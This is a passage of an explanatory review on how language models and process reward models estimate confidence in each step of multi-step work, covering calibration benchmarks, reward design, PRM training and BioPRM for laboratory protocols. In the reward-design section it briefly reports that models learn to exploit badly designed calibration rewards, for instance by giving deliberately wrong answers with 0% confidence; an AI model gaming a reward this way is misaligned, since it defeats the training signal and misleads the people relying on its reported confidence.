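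#### Confidence that doesn't add up

A model's confidence that every step so far is correct (its on-track confidence) should fall as steps accumulate, to about 77% after five steps at 95% each. But at the first error, on-track confidence was on average within half a percentage point of confidence in the latest step. The models seem to have roughly repeated their confidence in the latest step instead of accounting for the earlier ones.

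Qwen's on-track confidence was 9.2 points higher than the product of its step confidences. The difference was below two points for the other models, but only because their step confidences were so close to 100% that the product barely fell. Twenty steps at Phi-4's 99.9% would still give 98%, so multiplying such numbers would not correct the overconfidence.

Theron also checked whether confidence recovered unusually fast after dropping at an error, which might hide the error from anyone watching the latest figure. Theron found no sign of this but had few drops to study.

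#### What happens when someone else supplies the doubt

Theron's second experiment tested whether the models would respond to low confidence if it appeared in the text. Theron cut off each attempt just after its first wrong step, replaced both percentages with 95%, 50% or 10%, and let the model continue. In one version, the prompt also included an instruction to re-examine the work if on-track confidence was below 50%. Theron repeated the test after correct steps to see how much harm a false alarm would do.

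The table shows how often the models reached the right answer with that instruction in the prompt. The first figure in each cell is for a planted confidence of 95%, and the second is for 10%.

| Model | After a wrong step | After a correct step | Share of warnings that must be right to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.0% → 38.0% | 89.8% → 84.0% | 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.6% → 32.5% | 76.2% → 53.4% | 58.9% |
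| Mistral-7B | 6.9% → 9.4% | 69.3% → 58.3% | 81.4% |
| Phi-4 | 3.5% → 38.5% | 90.3% → 81.2% | 20.5% |

Even without the extra instruction, planted doubt helped every model recover from real errors, with gains of 3.7 to 22.5 points, though most of the errors remained uncorrected. So these models could act on doubt but rarely expressed it themselves at the right moment.

Warnings sometimes did more harm after correct steps than good after wrong ones. Llama gained about 16 points when warned after wrong steps and lost about 23 when warned after correct ones, so warnings would help it only if at least 58.9% of them were right. Phi-4's loss could be due to chance. In the earlier example, only 7.5% of the checker's warnings were right because so few steps were wrong. That is well below the share any of the four models would need for the gains to offset the losses.

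These results may not hold for current frontier models. The largest model had 14.7 billion parameters, none had the long reasoning training that is now standard, and the task was mathematics. Theron also didn't test whether the models would find their errors by re-reading the solution in a new session, or whether token probabilities reflected uncertainty that the percentages did not.

### Scoring each step or the whole answer

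If a model gives one score to a whole answer, that score may hide a single bad step among many good ones. Mavi, Jaroria and Sun (2025), in *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks*, tested this by scoring the same outputs as a whole and step by step. In the step-by-step scoring, they flagged the whole output if any step looked bad enough.

A small Llama model was trained for two tasks. In one, it solved school mathematics problems in about five steps, using a calculator. In the other, it answered a series of about 13 questions on a passage of text, and each answer counted as a step. The table gives the AUROC for several ways of scoring these outputs.

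| Source of the score | Maths, whole | Maths, by step | Conversation, whole | Conversation, by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's stated confidence | 0.556 | 0.546 | 0.502 | 0.624 |
| Certainty computed from its token probabilities | 0.649 | 0.395 | 0.523 | 0.849 |
| A small classifier that reads its internal activity | 0.608 | 0.750 | 0.792 | 0.919 |
| Review by an untrained Llama model | 0.586 | 0.676 | 0.522 | 0.613 |
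| Review by GPT-4.1 mini | 0.880 | 0.670 | 0.548 | 0.665 |
| A separate model trained to score answers | 0.843 | 0.907 | 0.689 | 0.952 |

In the conversations, every method worked better when it scored each step than when it scored the whole conversation. The model answered 81.2% of the questions correctly but got all of them right in only 16.1% of conversations. A method that scores the whole conversation therefore often has to detect two or three wrong answers among ten or more right ones.

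On the mathematics problems, stated confidence was close to chance whether it was scored by step or for the whole solution, and GPT-4.1 mini did much better when it judged the whole solution. Mavi and colleagues attribute its high score to its reasoning ability but don't explain why step scores were worse. Perhaps it could solve these short problems itself and compare the final results. Flagging an answer for its worst step also means that one false alarm is enough to flag a good solution.

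Mavi and colleagues applied the score based on token probabilities to each step in mathematics, and it performed worse than chance. They think the calculator was responsible, because its output changed the text between steps and distorted the probabilities. An agent that runs commands and reads their output might have the same problem.

Whole-answer scores have an advantage if only the final result matters, since a solution with a wrong step can still reach the right answer. When Mavi and colleagues counted a maths solution as correct if its final answer was right, the AUROC of GPT-4.1 mini's whole-answer score rose to 0.895. On the same measure, the separate trained model did about equally well scoring the whole answer at once (0.869) or step by step (0.872).

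But 60 of the 879 solutions had a wrong step and still reached the right answer. The trained model caught 60% of these when it scored each step and 37% when it scored the whole solution. GPT-4.1 mini caught 30% when it scored each step and 50% when it scored the whole solution. A laboratory protocol is similar in length to the conversations, but its steps depend on one another as they do in the maths problems, so it isn't clear which result would apply to it.

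### Newer models and longer reasoning

Stated confidence is more informative in the best recent models than in the small ones Theron tested. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions about arithmetic, physical situations, exact words in books and facts the models could not know. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and a human volunteer scored 0.105. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for choosing at random and always stating 25% confidence.

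Overconfidence was more common on harder questions. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) reports that all eight models it tested on MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult questions with images, were overconfident on average. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated, with average confidence 10.1 points above its accuracy, and the largest gap for any model was 59.6 points.

The gap can be larger still for long tasks. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose unsolved mathematical problems in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to solve. It solved nine (10.3%) of the 87 that turned out to be clearly stated and still open, compared with its average forecast of 61.7%.

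One gap can ruin a proof, just as one error can ruin a procedure, and the model's high forecasts often came from a promising first move that it couldn't develop into a full proof. The forecasts still helped to rank the problems. The model solved four of the 17 problems it had rated 75% or higher, compared with five of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.714, but this estimate is imprecise because there were only nine successes.

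Models remain overconfident even when they can read a complete record of their work. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, each model read the log of its own run and forecast its score on hidden test cases, rather than its probability of success. Every model's average forecast was too high, by amounts ranging from 13 points for Beam 1.0 to 40 points for Gemini 4 Argon.

#### Does longer reasoning help?

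More reasoning seems to improve calibration mainly when it also makes the answers more accurate. Mei and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, accuracy rose only slightly, because extra reasoning can't recover a fact that the model never learned. The ECE rose by more, as the models became more confident in their wrong answers.

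The results for GPT-5 were also mixed. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found Brier scores of 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high. Part of the improvement from low to standard may simply come from more correct answers.

*Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared the confidence that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated before and after solving a problem. Solving the problem often improved the estimate, but on logic questions Sonnet's expected calibration error rose from 0.341 to 0.472 and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. A long, careful-looking explanation is therefore not a reason for someone using a procedure to trust the stated confidence more.

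### Training models to report their confidence

Models learn to reason largely through reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards correct answers. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for miscalibration. If q is the model's stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

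y − (q − y)²

The second term is the Brier score of a single answer. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives the highest average score, 0.36. A model could avoid the penalty by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0%, but its score would be zero.

Log loss, another common penalty, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. With this penalty, honestly reporting 60% confidence would give an average reward of about −0.07, so a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score higher. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that models learn to exploit badly designed rewards of this general kind on realistic data.

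Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and tested it on that set and six others.

| Test | Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other sets | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
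| Six other sets | Correctness and calibration | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The calibration reward almost eliminated calibration error on familiar questions and removed about half of it on unfamiliar ones, with little change in accuracy on the familiar questions. Training on mathematics instead reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) on mathematics problems from 0.26 to 0.10. The model also learned to separate right answers from wrong ones, but its AUROC was below 0.7, and it still gave many wrong answers high confidence.

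Later work extends this to more than one confidence score per answer. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to estimate, before reasoning, how likely it is to solve the question and, afterwards, how likely its answer is to be right. *RL-ARC* (2026) has the model give its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. But a single score for all the reasoning doesn't show which step is wrong.

#### Training on outputs with many steps

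*LoVeC* (2025) comes closest to training a model to give its confidence in each written step. It uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to attach a confidence score from 0 to 10 to every sentence of a long factual answer. The training penalises a high score on a false sentence, but not the false sentence itself. A similar method could work for guides if somebody labelled enough steps. But a step can't always be judged on its own, as a sentence in a biography can. Whether an instruction to erase a card is right may depend on what comes later.

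In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B to state at every step how likely it was to complete the whole task. The tasks were set in simulated households, text adventures and an online shop. Training compared each estimate with the final outcome, so individual steps didn't have to be labelled. Because the estimates are about the whole task, they don't show whether the latest step was correct.

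On recorded attempts, training raised the AUROC of the model's confidence from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. Part of this gain came from how far the attempt had progressed. A formula using only the step number and the length of the output reached 0.79 to 0.86 and beat the trained confidence in two of the three environments. After Hathidara removed the influence of both, the trained confidence still had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81, while the untrained model's was near chance.

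When Hathidara trained the agent as it acted in the simulated household, the ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing its success rate. The AUROC over the first three steps rose by only 0.05 to 0.10. Most of the improvement came from distinguishing hard tasks from easy ones, which the agent could do from its first step. It was much worse at distinguishing successful attempts from failed ones at the same task. A user might learn from a similar score that a written guide is risky as a whole, but wouldn't learn which step to check.

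## Process reward models: training a checker to score each step

When Mavi and colleagues compared ways of scoring steps, a separate model trained for the task did much better than the answering model's own stated confidence. A process reward model (PRM) is a checker of this kind that gives each step of an output a score, usually between 0 and 1. Developers use the scores to choose the best of several answers, or as rewards when training other models. Most work on PRMs concerns mathematics, so it applies to procedures only by analogy. The main exception is BioPRM, a 2026 model for checking laboratory protocols.

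### Building a PRM

The developer first has to decide where each step ends. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained their solution-writing model to put each step on a new line, while Zhang and colleagues split solutions at blank lines. The choice affects what a score means. Suppose a protocol has 20 short instructions, each wrong 2% of the time. If another writer merges them in pairs, each of the ten longer steps is wrong about 4% of the time. A PRM calibrated on the short steps could overstate the reliability of the long ones.

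Next, each step needs a label. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people mark steps as positive, neutral or negative and stop at the first negative one. This produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The labelers were not perfect judges, since they qualified by agreeing with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. The finished PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems, more than a model trained only on final answers did.

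Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced them in *Math-Shepherd* with repeated continuations. As described in the first section, a model finishes each partial solution several times. To check the method, they labelled 160 steps by hand. The method's "hard" labels count a step as correct if any continuation succeeds. With four continuations per step, these labels matched the human ones 86% of the time.

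More continuations made the hard labels less accurate. If a model has a 10% chance of recovering from a wrong step, four attempts give a 34% chance that at least one succeeds and the wrong step is labeled correct. Sixteen attempts raise that chance to 81%. The soft label, which records the share of attempts that succeed, doesn't have this problem.

A third option is to have a language model judge each step. *PRO-Step* (2026), which studies models that search for information before answering, reports that the judge's labels matched the researchers' own 84% of the time on 50 outputs. The judge's agreement with a stronger model, corrected for chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer but only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning, where the judge had to decide whether a passage added anything useful.

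To turn a language model into a scorer, Zhang and colleagues replaced the part that predicts the next word with a small part that outputs one number. They then trained the model so that the number at the end of each step matched that step's label as closely as possible. The resulting PRM can score all the steps of a solution in one pass.

Most PRMs read from left to right, so a step's score can't reflect anything that comes later. In the weather-station guide, such a PRM would score step 6, which erases the memory card, before reaching step 15, which needs the card's contents.

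Because labelling stopped at the first error, Lightman's labellers judged each step only after accepting all the earlier ones. A PRM trained on these labels therefore estimates the chance that a step is right given that all earlier steps are right, which is one minus the hazard.

### Step correctness and the chance of success

A person marking a step judges whether it is right, while continuations measure how often a particular model reaches the right answer from that point, which is closer to a survival label. Zhang and colleagues call a model that predicts this chance of success a value model, and argue that training a PRM on continuations turns it into one.

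In mathematics, a solution can recover from a wrong step and still reach the correct answer. *ProcessBench* (2024) is a collection of 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first wrong step, if there was one. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the share containing a wrong step ranged from 3.5% for the easiest problems to 51.8% for the hardest. Continuation labels would probably count many of these steps as correct, because the right answer could still be reached from them. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) notes that this overestimation is worse for models that reflect on their work.

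Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on labels from three sources to see how much the source matters. They tested whether each PRM could find the first error in the ProcessBench solutions, and how often it picked a solution with the right final answer from eight attempts.

| Source of the labels | Training examples | ProcessBench score | Right answer picked from eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
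| A language model acting as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of the share of faulty solutions in which the PRM finds the first error and the share of sound solutions that it passes. The PRM trained on human labels scored highest, with less than a third of the data. On the hardest problems, it found the first error in 30% of faulty solutions and passed 86% of sound ones, compared with 12% and 54% for the PRM trained on continuations.

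The ranking reverses in the last column, though the differences there are small. A simple majority vote among the eight attempts did slightly better than any of the PRMs, at 66.2%. Picking a correct final answer requires forecasting success, so a PRM can do it fairly well while missing most of the faulty steps. Someone deciding whether to start a protocol needs that forecast, but repairing the protocol requires knowing which step is wrong.

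The two kinds of label can also be used together. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions where the judge's labels and the continuation-based labels agreed on the position of the first error. About 40% of the data remained, but a PRM trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) trains one model to predict separately whether the current step is correct and how likely the solution is to succeed eventually.

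Even people who agree to judge only the step itself may apply different standards. *LeanPRM* (2026) labels steps by translating them into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and marks the first step that lacks a justification. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it makes the solution invalid. *LeanPRM* suggests that this difference explains most of its PRM's shortfall on ProcessBench, but does not test this directly. A correct step can also be labeled "incorrect" because its translation fails, as in one example where the translation used the wrong name for a theorem.

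Laboratory protocols would raise the same difficulty. One reviewer might reject "centrifuge briefly" because it gives no speed or time, while another might accept it because any experienced scientist would know what to do. The share of steps labeled wrong, and therefore the right level of confidence, depends on the reviewer.

### Good rankings with wrong probabilities

Choosing the best of several answers depends only on the order of their scores, so a PRM can choose well even if all its scores are too high, like Cora's forecasts in the first section. A developer who tests PRMs only by having them pick answers would not notice that the scores are too high.

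The choice of training data can also distort the probabilities. Lightman and colleagues mostly labelled wrong solutions that their current PRM had rated highly, because these taught the PRM the most. Only 14.2% of the labelled solutions ended in a right answer, so the frequency of errors differed from that in ordinary output. Their largest PRM also slightly favoured the "correct" label, so when they used it to label data for smaller models, they treated a step as wrong if the PRM gave it more than a 20% chance of being wrong.

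*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) compares PRM scores for partial solutions with how often models succeed from those points. Six language models wrote solutions to competition problems, and each model then continued its own partial solutions many times. The main PRM tested, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B from Zhang and colleagues, usually gave scores higher than the share of continuations that succeeded, especially for weaker models and harder problems.

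PRM scores can be miscalibrated partly because the PRM has no information about which model will finish the solution. A half-finished solution is more likely to reach a correct answer if a strong model continues it, so a single score can't be calibrated for both strong and weak models. A single score for a laboratory protocol would have the same problem if both students and experienced scientists followed the protocol.

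#### Correcting the scores

Park and colleagues retrained the output part of the PRM on 500 problems to give several estimates of the success rate instead of one. The true rate should exceed the 50% estimate, or median, half the time, and the more cautious 10% estimate about nine times out of ten. For an estimate r at level β, the penalty is β(p − r) if the true rate p is higher, and (1 − β)(r − p) if it is lower. At the 10% level, guessing too high is penalized nine times as much as guessing too low by the same amount, so training pushes the estimate down.

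The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) of the PRM's scores before the correction and of its median estimates after it. The MATH500 problems are similar to those used for the correction, and the AIME problems are harder.

| Model writing the solutions | ECE on MATH500 | ECE on AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 → 0.094 | 0.236 → 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 → 0.152 | 0.284 → 0.078 |
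| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 → 0.086 | 0.355 → 0.098 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 → 0.086 | 0.508 → 0.069 |

Part of the large improvement on AIME comes from the difficulty of the problems. Llama-3.2-1B solved only 0.4% of them, so a PRM that nearly always predicts failure will have an ECE close to zero. Park and colleagues also report a version of the measure that weights every confidence group equally, regardless of size. By that measure, the error for Llama-3.1-8B on AIME was still 0.399 after the correction, so the rarer predictions, probably the optimistic ones, remained far from the actual success rates.

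Standard corrections worked less well on the harder problems. They apply one formula to every score, so two steps with the same score always get the same adjustment. Retraining lets the adjustment depend on the kind of problem and on how far the solution has progressed.

Overestimated success has a practical cost when someone uses the score to decide how many attempts to make. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the number needed for a chance C of at least one success is

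ln(1 − C)/ln(1 − p)

If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, seven attempts give a 99% chance of at least one success. If each has a 10% chance, it takes 44. Someone who believes the chance is 50% when it is actually 10% will stop after seven attempts and have only a 52% chance of success.

Park and colleagues saw this happen when they tested Llama-3.2-1B on MATH500. With the uncorrected scores, their method generated about one solution per problem out of a possible 64, and the model solved 22.8% of the problems. With the corrected 10% estimate, the method used 64% of the possible attempts and the model solved 46.2%, close to the 47.6% it solved with all 64 attempts. A laboratory that trusts an inflated score could similarly buy enough reagent for one attempt when it needs enough for several.

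### Giving each score its own reliability

The success rates that PRMs learn from are rough estimates. If a partial solution's true success rate is 75%, 16 continuations will produce 12 successes on average, but 10 or 14 would be unsurprising. Ordinary training treats the observed rate as exact.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, instead trained a PRM, called BetaPRM, to predict a whole range of plausible success rates. It gives two numbers for each step: the expected success rate μ, and a concentration κ, which is higher when the PRM is surer of μ. The standard deviation of the range is

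√(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1))

When μ is 75%, the standard deviation is about 4 percentage points if κ is 99 and about 22 if κ is 3. Training favours predictions that give a high probability to the observed count, such as 12 out of 16. It also penalises a high κ when μ is far from the observed share.

Li, Huang and colleagues tested BetaPRM on mathematical problems, many of which include pictures. When it used both numbers to choose among 16 solutions, its accuracy averaged 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher than an ordinary PRM's across four sets of problems. The two were about equally good at detecting wrong steps. A method that used κ to decide when to stop generating solutions produced 17% to 34% less text, with slightly better accuracy.

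These results show that κ contains useful information, but they don't test calibration. That would require computing the expected calibration error (ECE) for μ and counting how often the true success rate falls within the predicted range.

For someone who will follow a guide once, an estimate of 75% for a step implies the same chance of success whether its spread is 4 points or 22. The spread matters while there is still time to gather evidence, because an expert's opinion is more likely to change the estimate with the wider spread. That makes the step with the wider spread the better one to ask about.

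### What a hundred labels can correct

Retraining part of a PRM takes many continuations, but a correction that takes much less work can be enough when the new cases resemble the labelled ones. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested a formula with two adjustable numbers, fitted to a small labelled set. They used it to correct a "decision model" built by their company, FuturixAI. The model takes a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a step is correct, and gives each answer a probability. It was not trained on step labels.

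They tested the model on the 16,548 labelled steps in ProcessBench, together with Zhang's PRM and an ordinary language model of similar size.

| Checker | AUROC | ECE before correction | ECE after | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language model | 0.940 | 0.211 | 0.015 | 0.058 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.954 | Not reported | 0.012 | 0.051 |
| Decision model | 0.972 | 0.073 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

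Correcting the decision model with a hundred labelled solutions reduced its ECE from 0.073 to 0.011. Each solution had about five labelled steps on average, so the correction used nearly 500 judgements of single steps. That is still a modest amount of work, and a team could label a hundred laboratory protocols in the same way.

After the correction, the three checkers are almost equally well calibrated and differ mainly in resolution. The ordinary language model's probabilities were the worst calibrated at first, but a simple formula removed nearly all of the error. A formula like this can't raise the model's AUROC, because it doesn't change the order of the scores.

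#### Where the correction fails

In a separate test, Agnihotri and Kapoor scored whole answers instead of steps. They fitted the correction on mathematics and applied it unchanged to four other subjects. It lowered the decision model's ECE to between 0.074 and 0.088 on general knowledge, instruction following and graduate-level science. On code, the ECE fell only from 0.162 to 0.142. Before the correction, code answers with scores above 0.9 were right 74% of the time.

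Agnihotri and Kapoor point out that a model that reads code without running it can miss a rare case in which the code fails. A PRM for installation guides would have the same limitation, since the text of a command doesn't show whether a package is still available. Refitting the formula on 100 code answers lowered the ECE to 0.090, but refitting only makes the scores more cautious on average and can't identify which answers contain the hidden fault.

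The correction can also fail within one subject if the difficulty changes. On mathematics problems that a small model usually got wrong, the corrected scores averaged 28%, but only 17% of the answers were right. A formula fitted to routine protocols could also give scores that are too high for unusual ones.

### BioPRM: scoring the steps of a laboratory protocol

Biological protocols lack the known final answers used to check continuations in mathematics. In *BioPRM*, Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their PRM on planted errors. They had a language model alter published protocols, and the labels record which step is wrong. Without seeing the labels, two people with biological expertise independently reviewed each sample the team had collected itself. The altered protocols derived from SciRecipe, an existing collection, had no further manual review.

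BioPRM takes the scientist's request and the complete protocol as input. Each step has three fields: an action, the objects involved, and parameters such as temperature or time. BioPRM does not receive a reference protocol or experimental result.

BioPRM gives each step a score for the chance that it is wrong and a prediction of the most likely type of error, and it gives the whole protocol a separate error score. The whole-protocol score doesn't have to agree with the step scores, so BioPRM can flag a protocol without flagging any of its steps. The scientist would then know that something may be wrong but not where to look.

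The table shows the four types of error, with an F1 score for how well BioPRM finds and names each.

| Type | What is wrong | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The operation doesn't suit the procedure | 84.6% |
| Object | The material doesn't suit the operation | 71.9% |
| Parameter | An amount, time or other setting is wrong | 66.1% |
| State | The step needs something that isn't ready or is no longer available | 60.0% |

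One object error occurs in a protocol for assembling a genome. The second step should compare long stretches of sequenced DNA with a draft of the genome, but the changed version compares the draft with itself. The labels are local, since they mark only this step as wrong even though a later step depends on its result. BioPRM's score for a step therefore doesn't estimate the chance that the experiment can still succeed.

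#### Reading the whole protocol

BioPRM judges each step in context by combining the model's internal activity at the end of that step with its activity at the end of the protocol. In principle, this could let it flag an early step that destroys something a later step needs. Removing the whole-protocol information lowered the F1 score for finding wrong steps from 76.4% to 73.2% in the first stage of training.

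BioPRM still had the most trouble with links between steps. It caught and correctly named only 49% of state errors, such as a step that needs materials an earlier step has used up. Longer protocols probably offer more opportunities for such errors.

#### Training on matched pairs

The second stage of training used 10,586 pairs of protocols. The two protocols in a pair answer the same request and are identical except for one field in one step, which is right in one version and wrong in the other. If Δ is the amount by which the wrong version's error score exceeds the right version's, measured in log-odds, the penalty is

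ln(1 + e^(−Δ))

The penalty is 0.69 if the scores are equal and 0.05 if Δ is 3. The two versions of the protocol share a topic and style, so the PRM can reduce the penalty only by responding to the one change that matters.

This penalty depends only on the difference between the two scores, so raising both by the same amount leaves it unchanged, even if every score becomes far too high. Training on the pairs therefore teaches the PRM to rank steps. Only the ordinary step labels, which Shao, Ling and colleagues kept using alongside the pairs, push the scores toward realistic probabilities.

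The benefit of the pairs was also modest. Further training without them lowered the step F1 score from 76.4% to 74.0%, while further training with them raised it to 76.9%. Each version was trained only once, so the half-point gain could be due to chance.

#### Comparison with general models

Shao, Ling and colleagues tested BioPRM on 2,649 protocols with 11,701 steps. The first three columns of results are for steps, and the last two are for whole protocols.

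| Checker | Wrong steps caught | Correct steps flagged | Step flags that were right | Faulty protocols caught | Correct protocols flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioPRM | 70.3% | 1.6% | 85.0% | 79.6% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.8-flash-next | 50.6% | 2.7% | 67.2% | 50.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-6-luna | 56.6% | 8.4% | 41.3% | 75.2% | 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.6% | 10.6% | 35.7% | 75.5% | 50.0% |
| VersaPRM | 51.0% | 13.7% | 32.5% | 87.0% | 77.8% |
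| Med-PRM, adapted | 38.1% | 19.8% | 19.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Med-PRM, original format | 2.9% | 3.5% | 9.7% | 6.1% | 3.6% |

BioPRM caught more wrong steps than the general models and raised fewer false alarms. This is impressive for a model with about 8 billion parameters, but the comparison favours it. BioPRM was trained on thousands of errors planted in the same way as those in the test, and Shao, Ling and colleagues had tuned its threshold on similar protocols. The general models had no such training and had to answer with a single digit. The comparison did not include the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

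The step labels added little when judging whole protocols. Shao, Ling and colleagues also trained a model that gives only a whole-protocol verdict. Its average precision, which summarises the share of correct flags across all thresholds, was 91.8%, compared with 93.5% for BioPRM. BioPRM's main advantage is that it can also identify the faulty step.

#### False alarms in longer protocols

The test protocols are short, with an average of 4.4 steps and a maximum of seven. A false-alarm rate of 1.6% per step seems low, but the alarms add up in the same way as errors do. If they occur independently, the chance of at least one in a correct 20-step protocol is

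1 − 0.984²⁰ ≈ 0.28

BioPRM would flag at least one step in about 28% of correct 20-step protocols, compared with about 7% of correct protocols of average test length. At GPT-6-luna's rate of 8.4% per step, 83% of correct 20-step protocols would be flagged. If false alarms cluster, for example in protocols with unusual wording, fewer protocols would be affected. The calculation also assumes that the rate per step stays the same in longer protocols, which nobody has tested.

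The test set also has far more errors than a good set of protocols would. About half of its protocols are faulty, and 11.5% of all steps are wrong. In a hundred 20-step guides with 2% of steps wrong, BioPRM would catch about 28 of the 40 wrong steps and flag about 32 correct ones. Fewer than half of its flags would then be right, down from 85% in the test but still much better than the 7.5% for the imaginary checker in the section on laboratory and medical instructions.

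#### Whether the scores are probabilities

Shao, Ling and colleagues report no ECE or Brier score. The measures they report depend only on the order of the scores or on which side of a threshold each score falls, so these measures can't show whether 30% of the steps with an error score of 30% are wrong.

BioPRM flags a step if its error score is at least 0.76, the threshold that gave the highest F1 score on a separate set of protocols. F1 is twice the number of errors caught, divided by the sum of the steps flagged and the errors present. Flagging one more step that has a probability q of being wrong adds 2q to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 whenever q is more than half the current F1.

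For calibrated scores, the best threshold is half the highest achievable F1, so it can't be above 0.5. BioPRM's best threshold of 0.76 suggests that it overstates the chance of error for steps it scores in the middle of its range, whereas the mathematical PRMs overstated the chance of success. The evidence is weak, because F1 may change very little between 0.5 and 0.76.

Even perfect calibration on the test set wouldn't carry over to protocols with fewer errors. If the same kinds of error occurred in 2% of steps instead of 11.5%, a step with a calibrated error score of 50% would have only about a 14% chance of being wrong. A laboratory would need to recalibrate the scores on its own protocols, which would contain natural errors that BioPRM's test doesn't include.

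### PRMs from medicine

Researchers have also built PRMs for medicine. According to Shao, Ling and colleagues, one checks clinical notes and, like BioPRM, was trained on errors that a language model had inserted. Another, Med-PRM, scores the steps of medical reasoning using clinical guidelines. Shao, Ling and colleagues tested Med-PRM and VersaPRM, a PRM designed for reasoning in several subjects, on their laboratory protocols.

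Neither Med-PRM nor VersaPRM transferred well. In its original format, Med-PRM had an AUROC of 0.43 for finding wrong steps, slightly worse than chance. Adapting it to the task raised the AUROC to 0.64, but Med-PRM then flagged almost every protocol, right or wrong. VersaPRM reached 0.79, compared with 0.95 for BioPRM, and still flagged 78% of the correct protocols.

Part of the reason may be that the steps differ in kind. A step in medical reasoning makes a claim, such as that a symptom points to a certain disease, which a guideline can support or contradict. A protocol step gives an instruction, and whether it is right may depend on what is already in the tube. Medical procedures such as placing a feeding tube are closer to protocols, so a PRM trained on diagnosis might score their steps inaccurately too, even though they are also medical.

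## Combining step scores into one number and testing it

A process reward model, or a model's own report, can score every step, but someone deciding whether to start a procedure needs one number for the whole. The simplest ways to get one are to multiply the scores, or to take the lowest, the average or the last. Suppose a checker gives the six steps of a laboratory protocol these probabilities of being right:

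0.99, 0.97, 0.70, 0.98, 0.95, 0.99

The table shows each rule's result for these step scores, and its result if the protocol continues for another 14 steps that each score 0.99.

| Rule | Six steps | Twenty steps | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.62 | 0.54 | Any wrong step is fatal, and each score holds given that the earlier steps are right |
| Minimum | 0.70 | 0.70 | Only the weakest step matters |
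| Mean | 0.93 | 0.97 | Good steps make up for bad ones |
| Last score | 0.99 | 0.99 | The last score already takes account of everything before it |

Suppose each score is the step's true success rate and any wrong step makes the instructions fail. The chance that all six steps are right is then between 58%, if no two steps are ever wrong together, and 70%, if errors overlap as much as possible. The product of the scores always falls within the range calculated this way, and the lowest score is always the top of that range. In this example, the mean and the last score are far above the range.

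The mean can also rise as the risk of failure rises. A twenty-step protocol has more chances to fail than its first six steps alone, but its mean can be higher because the mean estimates the share of steps that are right.

The last score can stand for the whole procedure only if it covers the whole history. *Thesis Proposal* (Mao, 2026) describes one way to do this, which is to blend each new score with the previous running figure and lower that figure if the agent's last action had an unexpected result. If the new score has a weight of 0.4 and nothing unexpected happens, the running figure for the six-step protocol falls to 0.87 at step 3 and climbs back to 0.95 by step 6. The weak step is still just as likely to be wrong, but by then its score has little effect on the running figure.

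### Weighting the steps

The simple rules ignore where in a run a doubtful step occurs. *SAUP* (2024), short for Situation Awareness Uncertainty Propagation, is a method for agents that gives each step a weight according to the agent's situation. If Uₙ is the uncertainty of step n, Wₙ is its weight and N is the number of steps, the combined uncertainty is

√((1/N) × Σ(WₙUₙ)²)

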